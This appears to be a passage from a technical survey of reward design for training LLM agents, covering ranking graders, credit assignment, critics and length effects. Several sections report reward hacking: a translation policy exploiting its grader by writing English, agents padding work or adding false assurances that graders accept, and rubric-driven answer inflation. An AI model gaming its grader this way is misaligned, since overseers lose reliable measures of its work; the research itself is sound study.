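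In the tournament, the software shuffles the eight attempts and splits them into pairs, and the grader picks a winner from each pair. Every win earns a point, and winners go on to the next round. A single tournament takes seven grader calls and gives 3 points to the champion, 2 to the runner-up, 1 to each losing semi-finalist and none to the other four attempts. Half the group is therefore tied at the bottom, with an advantage of −0.83 each, while the champion has +2.02. Repeating the tournament with a new draw breaks many of these ties and gives another chance to attempts that met a strong opponent early. The software then rescales the points so that the best attempt has 1 and the worst has 0.

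The table gives the agents' scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports. The scores in the third and fourth columns come from the grader used in training, and those in the last column come from a language model that was not used in training.

| Reward during training | Grader calls per request | After one pass through the data | After two passes | Different grader, after one pass |
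|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score, GRPO | 8 | 38.60 | 32.14 | 30.45 |
| A score for each criterion, GRPO | 8 per criterion | 42.79 | 41.20 | 24.22 |
| A score for each criterion, GDPO | 8 per criterion | 40.61 | 50.71 | 33.53 |
| Share of wins over all pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.50 |
| One tournament | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 38.64 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 42.02 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 38.71 |
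| Four tournaments | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 43.06 |

Agents trained on comparisons did better than agents trained using GRPO with separate scores, and this time the grader had no extra evidence that could explain the gap. With one overall score, the agent improved at first but ended at 32.14, almost the same as the untrained model's 32.13. The agents trained on comparisons also scored higher with the other grader, so they hadn't simply learned to score well with the grader used in training.

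But separate scores didn't always do worse. GDPO, which normalises the rewards separately before combining them, caught up with the all-pairs method after two passes. This suggests that part of GRPO's problem came from how it combined the scores rather than from the scores themselves.

The evidence that tournaments beat comparing all pairs is weaker. Yang and colleagues report a 4.52-point lead over the all-pairs method, but that is for the best of ten tournament settings, five using pairs and five using groups of four. The ten settings averaged 51.8 after two passes, only 1.2 points above all pairs. Each result comes from a single training run, and the scores vary in ways that are hard to explain. Running three tournaments scored higher than running two after the first pass, but lower than running either two or four after the second. Differences of a few points between settings could easily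 be chance.

Training took 68 hours with three tournaments and 89 hours with all pairs, but an average of only 11 hours with separate scoring. Even a single tournament took 60 hours, although it needs one call fewer than giving each attempt an overall score. The number of calls is a poor guide to training time, partly because each comparison requires reading two reports and each round has to wait for the previous one.

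### Ranks from separate scores

A developer can get ranks without any comparisons by sorting the separate scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, did this with learned reward models. Because these models learn from comparisons, they may be right that one answer is better while being a poor guide to how much better it is. GOPO keeps only the order and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst:

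A_i = 2 − 4 × (rank_i − 1) / (G − 1)

Here the best answer has rank 1. For eight answers, the advantages from best to worst are +2, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. The method needs almost no more compute than ordinary GRPO.

The team compared GOPO and GRPO on summaries, chat and instruction following, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On summaries and chat, GPT-5 usually preferred the GOPO model's answers at the same stage of training, typically in 50% to 60% of comparisons. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Some of that speed may come from larger updates. With groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, and the team notes that GOPO's policy moves away from its starting point faster. GRPO with a higher learning rate might have closed part of the gap.

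Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, also found only small gains from turning scores into ranks. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on writing tasks using scores from each of two reward models, then repeated the training with ranks. Results on WritingBench rose from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with the other. Ranking preserves the order of the scores, so if a reward model wrongly scores a dull story above a good one, the ranks repeat the mistake.

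### Graders trained to rank

The same team had much more success with a reward model that it trained to read several answers together and rank them, which raised the WritingBench result to 81.33. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reading the answers together, because the ranking model also had different training data from the other two. The model takes four answers at a time, so a group of eight is split into two subgroups, and answers in different subgroups are not compared with each other.

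Niu and colleagues call their overall method RLRR, and they also use it where a program can check the answer. The program's verdict still provides most of the reward, and the rank adds a bonus:

r_i = v_i + 0.1 × tanh(R / rank_i − 1)

Here v_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, R is the lowest rank in the group, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. The bonus can't exceed 0.1, so a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one. But it separates answers that the program treats as equal, which lets the model learn from groups in which every answer is correct. The method also stops the advantages of correct answers from falling below −0.001, to avoid discouraging those that rank low.

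On eight mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4% with this reward and 53.4% with GRPO. On two sets of logic puzzles, it averaged 24.8% with this reward and 12.5% with GRPO. The final ranking also favours shorter correct answers, so these gains don't come from the ranking model alone. A similar bonus might suit agent tasks that have a database check, since it would distinguish between several successful attempts at the same task, such as issuing a refund.

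The translation study instead trained its ranking grader, GRRM, to explain its comparison before ranking and scoring the translations. GRRM learned first from rankings by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then through reinforcement learning, with the share of pairs it ordered correctly as its reward.

The benefit was clearest when the policy could exploit its grader. Yang and colleagues trained a translation model on several languages, using either GRRM or a similar grader that scored translations separately. With separate scores, the model often wrote English when it should have written another language. Its average score for translating English into seven other languages fell from 65.7 to 8.2 out of 100, whereas with GRRM it rose to 83.9. A fluent English sentence may look acceptable on its own, but the mistake is obvious next to a translation in the right language. For Chinese into English, where English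 is the correct output, the models trained with the two graders scored almost the same, at 89.9 and 89.0.

In *URPO* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues removed the separate grader. The policy writes eight answers to a request, then scores all eight in one prompt, and those scores become its rewards. To keep its scores in line with human judgment, the same training run includes sets of answers whose correct order is known. The policy's reward for ranking these is the share of pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

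A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 85.15 on RewardBench, a test of graders, slightly above a dedicated grader's 83.55. It also scored 16.46 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 12.08 for a model trained with that dedicated grader. Using one model as both policy and grader saves memory and lets the grader improve along with the policy. The risk is that the two have the same blind spots, so the model may write a false claim and then reward it.

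The next table compares what each method requires for a group of eight attempts. The third column counts an attempt each time the grader reads it.

| Method | How it ranks or scores the group | Attempts read, counting repeats | Tested on agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | one reading of all eight | 8 | yes |
| ArenaRL | 14 comparisons, each in both orders | 56 | yes |
| Tournament-GRPO | seven comparisons per tournament | 14 per tournament | yes, with at most eight turns |
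| GOPO | sorts eight separate scores | 8 | no |
| RLRR's ranking model | two readings of four | 8 | no |
| GRRM | one reading of the group | 8 | no |
| URPO | one reading by the policy itself | 8 | no |

The methods that save compute by reading a group together have mostly worked on short texts. GRRM's training groups held at most four translations, and its developers warn that accuracy may fall for much larger groups. Eight agent trajectories would also be far longer than eight translations. ArenaRL compares attempts in pairs, which keeps each reading to about 21,000 tokens on the trip-planning task, but the grader must read each attempt seven times on average.

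## What a ranking within a group cannot tell the agent

Ranking gives the best of eight attempts an advantage of about +1.53 and the worst about −1.53, however good or bad the group is. Eight Myrtle Beach plans get the same set of advantages whether they all meet every requirement or are all over budget. If they are all over budget, training makes the least bad failure more likely. A verifier would give all eight plans the same reward in either case, so the agent would learn nothing from them.

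### No pass mark

The table shows how many attempts ranking pushes in the wrong direction, assuming that the grader always places successes above failures.

| Successes among eight attempts | Failures that training encourages | Successes that training discourages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 |

Encouraging a failure can be useful. A plan that is $20 over budget is closer to success than one with no return flight, and learning to write plans like the over-budget one may lead to the first success. But this works only if the grader can put failures in a sensible order, and graders seem to do worst on tasks where success is rare. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) had a language model rank candidate answers to each question. On the questions with the fewest correct candidates, the model's ordering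 of right and wrong answers was worse than chance. Its rankings were still worse on questions where correct candidates were rarer when every pool held two correct answers and six wrong ones, so the number of correct answers shown to the grader doesn't explain the pattern.

Ranking keeps producing full-sized updates even after the agent has mastered a task and every attempt in a group succeeds. By then, the agent's plans may differ mainly in features that happen to raise their rank with the grader.

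Developers also can't use the reward to track the agent's progress. The average rank reward in a group is always 0.5, so the reward curve stays flat whether the agent gets better or worse. To see progress, developers have to compare the agent's work with something fixed, such as another model's plans.

### A check before the ranking

One remedy is to rank only the attempts that pass a success check. Suppose failures get a reward of 0 and successes get between 0.5 and 1, depending on their rank. In a group with three successes, those three get advantages of +1.87, +1.22 and +0.57, and each failure gets −0.73. If no attempt in a group succeeds, they all get a reward of 0 and the group provides no signal.

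When all eight attempts succeed, the advantages still run from +1.53 to −1.53, or from +0.25 to −0.25 if they aren't divided by the standard deviation. RLRR almost eliminates negative advantages for correct answers.

This remedy depends on an accurate check of which attempts pass. Where no program can do the checking, a grader has to, and this brings back false positives. If the grader accepts 15% of failures, as the most accurate grader on the phone tasks does, it will pass at least one attempt in 73% of the groups where all eight failed. If it passes exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, which is more than ranking alone would give it. A grader that accepts 3% of failures would pass at least one attempt in only 22% of such groups, which is another reason to prefer a strict grader on hard tasks.

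### Long readings, order and cycles

Reading a whole group at once becomes impractical for a grader as attempts get longer. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) allow a coding agent up to 128,000 tokens per attempt. Eight attempts could therefore total about a million tokens, far more than the inputs on which graders struggled in Plan-RewardBench. Even comparing two attempts at a time could mean reading up to 256,000 tokens.

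The order in which the grader reads the attempts can also change the result. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three models compared pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. A grader that picked one of the two answers at random would be inconsistent about half the time.

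Newer models can have the same problem. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reports that on one set of long answers, GPT-5.2 chose the same position before and after the answers were swapped for 55.6% of pairs. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons of summaries. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in 142 comparisons, with only a slight overall preference for the second position.

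According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. That is also when developers have the most reason to use ranking.

Grading each pair in both orders removes the position bias, but information is still lost. If the grader picks whichever plan is shown second both times, each plan gets one win and the comparison ends in a tie. When the grader reads eight attempts together, they can be arranged in 40,320 orders. A developer could use eight orders in which every attempt appears once in each position, but for the trip that would take about 660,000 tokens.

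Shuffling the attempts before a single reading takes no extra tokens and turns a consistent position bias into random noise, which the agent can't exploit because it doesn't control where its attempt appears. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which uses a grader to choose between solutions to reasoning puzzles, did not shuffle the attempts between its three readings and lists this as a limitation.

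Comparisons can also form a cycle. A grader might prefer plan A to plan B for its flights, B to C for its hotel, and C to A for its schedule. In a knockout between the three, one plan sits out the first round and then meets the winner of the other two. The plan that sits out always wins, so the draw alone decides which gets the highest reward. Comparing every pair instead gives each plan one win, which shows that there is no clear order.

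Cycles seem fairly rare with good graders. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o's preferences had no consistent order in 2% of the sets of three answers in one collection, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. A group of eight attempts contains 56 sets of three, so even a 2% rate implies about one inconsistent set per group. The rate was higher for a weaker grader and when graders reasoned before comparing, although reasoning made them more accurate. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that cycles are more common among items of similar quality. Scoring each attempt separately can't produce cycles, because any set of numbers has an order.

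### One rank for every step

Even a perfect ranking gives the same advantage to everything the agent wrote in an attempt. Suppose the agent succeeds in half of its attempts at the trip. In one attempt, it picks an expensive flight that cuts its chance of success to 10%, then finds an unusually cheap room and succeeds anyway. If V is the policy's chance of success from a given point, the credit for a step is

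credit = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

By this measure, the flight gets −0.4 and the steps that rescued the plan share +0.9. If GRPO used a success check as the reward and didn't divide by the standard deviation, it would give every token about +0.5, so training would encourage the expensive flight too. Mishra and colleagues trace the problem to GRPO's group average, which estimates V only at the start of the task, while crediting a later step requires V at that step.

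*TrajEvolve* (2026) tests whether a step mattered by deleting it from a successful attempt, replaying the remaining actions and checking whether the task still succeeds. In an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent spent its first four steps exploring two irrelevant drawers. All four steps were redundant, so they received no credit. This test doesn't work on failed attempts, so *TrajEvolve* uses the results from successful ones to train a model that looks for the first mistake in a failed attempt.

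### Testing the decisive segment

Replaying a task from every step would take too much computation. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a grader to choose which part to test. Their method, ProVer, has three stages:

1. **Propose.** The grader reads one successful attempt in full and short previews of the failed ones, which it can also search. It looks for a difficulty that defeated the failed attempts and picks the segment, at most four turns long, in which the successful attempt got past it.
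2. **Verify.** Software restores the task to its state just before the segment and just after it. The current policy then continues eight times from each point.
3. **Credit.** If the policy succeeds more often from the later point, the method adds the difference in success rates to the advantage of every token in the segment.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Jung and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so each success has an advantage of +0.75. Suppose also that, for a segment of one successful attempt, the policy succeeds in two of eight continuations from before the segment and six of eight from after it. The difference, 0.5, is added to the advantage of the segment's tokens, which becomes +1.25. The rest of the attempt keeps +0.75.

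The grader's output is never used as a reward, so a bad proposal mostly wastes computation. But eight continuations are a small sample. If a segment made no difference and the policy had a 25% chance of success from both points, chance would still produce a positive result about 39% of the time. Since the method ignores negative results, these errors can only add credit.

The table shows average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated shop), and a set of search questions. The policies were Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters.

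| Training method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.07 | 60.12 |
| GRPO with extra attempts to match ProVer's | 53.60 | 59.79 |
| CriticSearch (a grader labels individual steps) | 54.26 | 62.28 |
| ProVer with randomly chosen segments | not tested | 59.7 |
| ProVer | 59.43 | 64.40 |

ProVer outperformed GRPO by 5.36 and 4.28 points (9.91% and 7.12% in relative terms). Neither extra attempts without step credit nor testing random segments helped, so the grader's choice of segment seems to matter. On the search questions, 62.5% of the segments the grader proposed raised the measured success rate, compared with 19.5% of random segments.

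A stronger grader didn't help further. With GPT-5.4 choosing the segments, the 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 62.4, two points less than with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The scores are averages over repeated tests, not repeated training runs, so differences of this size, including ProVer's two-point lead over CriticSearch with the larger model, may be due to chance.

With the 4-billion-parameter policy, ProVer generated only 2.4% to 16.8% more tokens than GRPO. Training steps took 10% longer on ALFWorld but 62% longer on the search questions. The method also needs an environment that software can restore to a point partway through a task, and a way to tell whether each continuation succeeded. For an open-ended travel plan, a grader would have to judge up to 16 extra plans for each group.

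### Credit when every attempt fails

ProVer needs a successful attempt to examine and uses only groups with one to three successes in eight attempts. Early in training, most groups may have no successes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *TRCA* that 96.5% of a small model's attempts at several kinds of long task failed and that 85.6% of its groups contained no success. If every task had been equally hard, about 75% of groups of eight would have had none, so the successes were probably concentrated on easier tasks.

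Human annotators and a language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts gave useful information about what the agent was doing right or wrong. TRCA turns this information into rewards for individual steps. Before training, a language model writes criteria for each type of task. A step earns credit for revealing relevant information or completing part of the task, and loses credit if the environment can't carry it out. When planning a trip, for example, finding a return fare might count as information and choosing a valid pair of flights as progress. The training code checks these criteria against what happened at each step, without calling a grader.

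An agent could collect step rewards by repeating an easy step. TRCA therefore gives much less credit when an attempt meets a criterion it has already met. With the weights that Zhang and colleagues chose, a repeat earns a fifth as much as the first time. When every attempt in a group fails, TRCA sets the group advantage to zero, and the step rewards become the main signal.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA succeeded on 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 83.3% and 75.0% for GRPO. GraphGPO, which derives step credit from successful attempts, scored 93.3% and 80.3%, so most of the gain over GRPO doesn't depend on TRCA's approach. These results can't be compared directly with ProVer's because the models and training settings were different.

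The criteria don't have to be rules. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a model that estimates the probability that each step made progress. In one group where all eight attempts failed, the model gave high scores to opening the fridge and picking up a potato, and scores near zero to actions that did nothing. Training can then reward the useful steps without rewarding the whole failed attempt. Useful steps are fairly easy to identify in a household simulator, but in a research report, a search may look productive without contributing to the answer.

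### Step rewards from whole-trajectory preferences

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, derive step rewards from comparisons between whole attempts, so nobody has to label or test individual steps. They train a second language model alongside the policy to give preferred attempts a higher probability than rejected ones. The reward for a step is then

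r_step = β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the second model assigns to the step, p_old is the probability that the policy assigned to it before the update, and β sets the scale. If the second model assigns an early check of the return fare a probability of 0.3 and the policy assigned it 0.2, the reward is +0.41β. If the second model assigns it 0.1 instead, the reward is −0.69β. The method normalises these rewards across all the steps in the group and adds the result to each attempt's ordinary advantage.

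The preferences can come from a grader, so the method can be used on tasks where no program can check success. On SOTOPIA, a set of role-played conversations in which each participant has a private goal, the method raised goal completion by up to 14% when the model talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o.

Ranking attempts within a group doesn't remove the need for an absolute standard. On SOTOPIA, an attempt counts as a positive example only if its goal-completion score is above 6, so a group of poor conversations provides none. The division of credit among steps is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the step rewards add up to the value of the whole attempt, apart from a constant, but this doesn't ensure that each step gets the right share. A harmless habit that happens to be common in preferred attempts could still earn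 credit.

### GLM-5.2's return to a critic

In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model for coding and other long tasks. Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO but went back to a critic for this one. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the tasks were so long that Z.ai divided each attempt into pieces, which made group averages hard to calculate. One attempt might produce three pieces and another seven, and the pieces would differ in length and starting situation. A critic avoids this problem by predicting the reward from wherever a piece begins.

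Hou and colleagues give other reasons for abandoning groups. Under GRPO, a finished attempt has to wait for the slowest one in its group. If the policy keeps training in the meantime, the finished attempt comes from an outdated version by the time it is used. Real users also typically give feedback on only one attempt at a request. Under their method, SAO, the policy makes a single attempt at each task and trains on it as soon as it ends. Z.ai used SAO in GLM-5.2's agent training.

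SAO's critic estimates the expected reward, V, throughout the attempt, so a step that lowers V can get a negative advantage even if the attempt succeeds. The advantage calculation skips the tools' replies by linking the end of one action directly to the start of the next.

A critic roughly doubles the memory needed for training, and its early predictions are unreliable. Hou and colleagues therefore train it on a large amount of data before reinforcement learning begins, then update it twice for every update to the policy. *Li²SAO* (2026) tries to reduce the errors of an untrained critic by combining it with group comparisons. *SAPO* (2026) avoids a separate critic by having a single model choose actions and predict their value.

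Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a model with 30 billion parameters, far smaller than GLM-5.2. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, with Python available, ordinary GRPO reached 84.2% before training collapsed. Adding a new rule that ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model made the attempt raised GRPO's score to 93.5%. SAO, which uses the same rule, reached 97.3%. The rule accounts for more of the improvement than the switch to single attempts with a critic. Each SAO batch also contained 128 different problems, against 16 for GRPO, so greater variety may explain part of the remaining gain.

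SAO solved 29.8% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and GRPO with the same rule solved 27.0%. The difference of 14 problems could be due to chance.

It is also unclear how finely to divide the credit. Hou and colleagues got better results by estimating value at every token than at every step, while Liu and colleagues found that token-level rewards made agent training unstable. The two teams used different methods and tasks, so both may be right.

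### What the critic learns from

A critic doesn't replace the grader, because the critic learns to predict rewards that must come from somewhere else. When Hou and colleagues trained a model to write in a user's preferred style, another language model, GLM-4.7, judged each text's quality and style. A text earned a reward of 1 only if it passed both checks.

The critic learns to predict the grader's scores, including its mistakes. If the grader always accepts plans that end with a false assurance, the critic will predict a higher reward as soon as the agent writes one. Training will then give the assurance itself a positive advantage. Assigning credit more precisely could therefore help the agent find a weakness in the grader sooner.

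Ranks are also a poor target for a critic. The same plan might get 1 in a weak group and 0 in a strong one, so its reward depends on attempts that aren't in the critic's input. With only one attempt per task, there is nothing to rank. The critic needs scores that mean the same thing across attempts, so the grader must again score each plan on its own, choosing between values as close as 0.84 and 0.86.

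## How grading changes length when no reward mentions length

Grades can make an agent's attempts longer or shorter even if nothing in the reward refers to length. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports both effects when training a model to reason about audio. Responses shrank almost to nothing with ordinary GRPO and a reward for the outcome, but grew uncontrollably with rubric scores and no penalty for length. An agent on a long task may face several such pressures at once, from the rubric, the grader, the limits on each attempt or the training formula.

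### Rubrics that ask for efficiency

Some rubrics favour short work without measuring length. Kaizen, a tool for evaluating coding agents (source code on docs.rs), instructs its grader to penalise redundant tool calls and reward sessions that "reach the goal with minimal steps". Kaizen only evaluates agents, but the same instruction in a training rubric would affect what an agent learns. OpenPipe's example custom rubric for RULER begins with an instruction to prioritise concise and clear responses. It also rewards citing sources, which requires extra text and, for an agent, extra searches.

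Users want fewer steps for good reason, since every search takes time and costs money. But the grader has to distinguish redundant steps from useful ones, which is difficult. Checking a hotel's minimum stay a second time is wasteful unless something has changed, such as the agent moving the travel dates.

### When every attempt succeeds

A grader may still find differences between attempts that all succeed, and brevity may be the only one left.

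Suppose all eight Myrtle Beach plans meet every requirement. In six attempts the agent rechecked the hotel's rules before finishing, and in two it didn't. The grader gives the six longer attempts 0.88 and the two shorter ones 0.90. Under GRPO, the shorter attempts get advantages of +1.73 and the longer ones get −0.58, so training discourages the check.

This can happen even if the check is worth making. Suppose that skipping it ruins one plan in 20, that a ruined plan scores 0.30, and that plans with the check never fail. Attempts then average 0.87 without the check and 0.88 with it. But in about 90% of groups neither of the two shorter attempts fails, and both get the full +1.73. When one fails, its low score raises the standard deviation, and dividing by this larger number limits the failed attempt's advantage to −2.64. Averaged over all groups, skipping the check has an advantage of +1.46.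 Without the division, the average is −0.0075, so training would very slightly favour the check.

### Limits that turn long attempts into failures

Developers limit how many tokens, turns or minutes an attempt can take. An agent that reaches the limit usually has no final answer to grade, so it gets a reward of zero.

Suppose a quick approach to a task always finishes and succeeds half the time. A thorough approach succeeds in 70% of the attempts that finish, but 40% of its attempts reach the length limit and earn no reward. Its overall success rate is 42%, so training favours the quick approach. With a higher limit, training might have favoured the thorough one. The limit acts as a length penalty that is zero for attempts that finish within it and equal to the whole reward for those that don't.

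Running out of room can be common, as it was for ArenaRL's research agent after imitation training.

One remedy is to leave unfinished attempts out of the update. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that penalising these attempts adds noise to the reward, because a response that was going well gets the same zero as one that was going badly. They also report that leaving them out helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. This may be because attempts that reach a long limit are more often stuck in a loop, which training should discourage.

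### Graders that prefer more text, or less

Researchers have repeatedly found that graders favour longer answers, but current models differ in this preference. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026) uses two comparisons to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In the first, the longer answer adds only filler. In the second, the shorter answer is a truncated version of the longer one, so the longer answer is better.

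Three of the four graders favoured filler, by between 0.24 and 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. Claude slightly disfavoured it, at −0.12. All four chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so the three that favoured filler could also detect real content.

Learned reward models differ too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, written in concise and verbose forms.

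| Reward model | Chose the correct solution when it was concise | Chose the correct solution when it was verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

Four of the five graders did better when the correct solution was concise, so training against them might shorten a policy's answers. The exception was DeBERTa, which did better when the correct solution was verbose.

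A grader that checks individual steps can also favour short ones. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini underrated reasoning steps of up to 200 characters by 7 to 10 percentage points and longer steps by about 30 points. Long steps tend to come late in a solution and to contain calculations, so length may not be the cause. A policy rewarded by this grader could still get more reward by writing shorter steps.

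For agents, extra length often means extra actions. Wang and colleagues describe an "effort bias", in which graders give credit for needless tool calls. This bias would push an agent towards longer trajectories.

### BabelJudge's padding test

*BabelJudge* tests whether a grader favors longer trajectories by padding a correct trajectory with repeated steps that contribute nothing. The grader compares the original with the padded copy once in each order. Its trajectory-length bias is the share of comparisons in which it picks the padded copy.

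*BabelJudge* defines this test but gives no results for trajectories. Its results are for written answers padded with repeated sentences and judged by one grader, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. Each language had ten original answers, with two amounts of padding and two orders, for a total of 40 verdicts. The grader preferred the padded answer in 3 of the 40 verdicts in English, 7 in Arabic, 7 in Swahili and 10 in Hindi.

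These numbers are too small to compare languages reliably. Unless ties were common, the grader picked the original far more often than the padded copy in every language, so a policy that repeated itself would usually lose. But repeated sentences are easy for a grader to catch, and an agent is more likely to learn padding that looks like work, such as a few extra hotel searches with slightly different filters.

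### Rewards for adding content

A grader with no preference for length can still make answers longer if the rubric mostly lists things to include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a specific fact or a safety warning. Only 8.6% went to criteria against making errors or breaking constraints.

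During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Graders working without the rubric raised their completeness rating from 4.56 to 5.63 out of 7, but lowered conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00. When the team compared answers to the same question, longer ones met more of the criteria about including content (a correlation of 0.53), while length was almost unrelated to the criteria about avoiding faults. The team doesn't claim that the rubric caused the growth, but it clearly created an incentive to write more, because an extra paragraph might earn a point and would seldom lose one.

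The trip rubric has the same weakness. An agent can add a rainy-day suggestion, a restaurant list and packing advice to try to meet more criteria, and no criterion penalises an itinerary that is too long to use.

A bonus for late progress may also favour long attempts. *Marathoner* (2026) trains agents for very long tasks with a reward of 1 if the result passes every test, plus 0.5 if a language model judges that the agent did highly valuable work in the later stage of the attempt. The bonus is meant to keep agents productive during long runs, but an agent that solves the task quickly may have no later stage in which to earn it. If all eight attempts pass and four earn the bonus, those four get advantages of +1 and the other four get −1.

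### The length term in GRPO

The training formula can affect length even with a perfect grader. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each attempt before it averages over the group. Leaving aside the limit on the size of updates, the push on each token in attempt i is proportional to

A_i / L_i

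Each token's update is weighted by A_i/L_i, where A_i is the attempt's advantage and L_i is the number of tokens the agent wrote. If two successes have the same advantage, each token of a 2,000-token success is reinforced four times as strongly as each token of an 8,000-token success. Training therefore favours short successes. Among failures, the same division gives longer attempts a smaller penalty per token.

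Dr. GRPO replaces L_i with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, and drops the division by the standard deviation. The table compares the pushes under the two methods, in ten-thousandths, for a group of four attempts with rewards of 1 or 0, with Dr. GRPO's constant set to 10,000.

| Attempt | Tokens | Push per token, GRPO | Push per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short success | 2,000 | +5.00 | +0.50 |
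| Long success | 8,000 | +1.25 | +0.50 |
| Short failure | 2,000 | −5.00 | −0.50 |
| Long failure | 8,000 | −1.25 | −0.50 |

Under Dr. GRPO, the pushes no longer depend on the attempt's length. They are also smaller overall, but a developer can offset this with a higher learning rate.

In this group, the length term makes successes shorter and failures longer. It has little net effect on average length, because GRPO encourages the short success as strongly as it discourages the short failure. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the term matters little in GRPO because successes and failures contribute about equally to each update. In GSPO, one of the methods that ArenaRL was compared with, successes tend to dominate the updates, so responses get steadily shorter.

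Liu and colleagues compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains slowed, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Wrong answers on five benchmarks were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes to GRPO, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the length term.

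Other measurements suggest a modest effect early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 school mathematics problems averaged 281 tokens before training and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct answers stayed at 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones, which fits the idea that the extra length comes from failures.

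Returning to a critic, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.2, doesn't necessarily remove the length term. The formula for Proximal Policy Optimization doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they listed did.

### Telling the causes apart

Graders can't be the only cause of growing length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) treats it as a problem both with rewards that a program can verify and with rewards based on human preferences. The length term can't be the only cause either. Huang and colleagues used the Dr. GRPO variant, which has no length term, and their results on AlpacaEval, which reports both an ordinary win rate and one adjusted for length, still suggest that grading changed answer length.

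| Model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 31.9% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on rubric-based scores | 42.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 55.2% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on rubric-based scores | 65.3% | 68.9% |

More than half of Llama's gain disappears after the adjustment for length, so its answers probably got longer. Qwen's gain is larger after it, which suggests that its answers didn't. The same grader scored both models in training, so the effect of its grades on length seems to depend on the model being trained.

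Changing only the grader would test whether one grader's quirks are making answers longer. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models with GRPO on rubric-based scores from up to 12 graders. They compared how well the resulting models scored, but didn't trace the outcomes to particular grading errors. If answers grew by about the same amount under every grader, one grader's quirks couldn't be the cause. The growth could still come from a preference the graders share, the rubrics or the training method.

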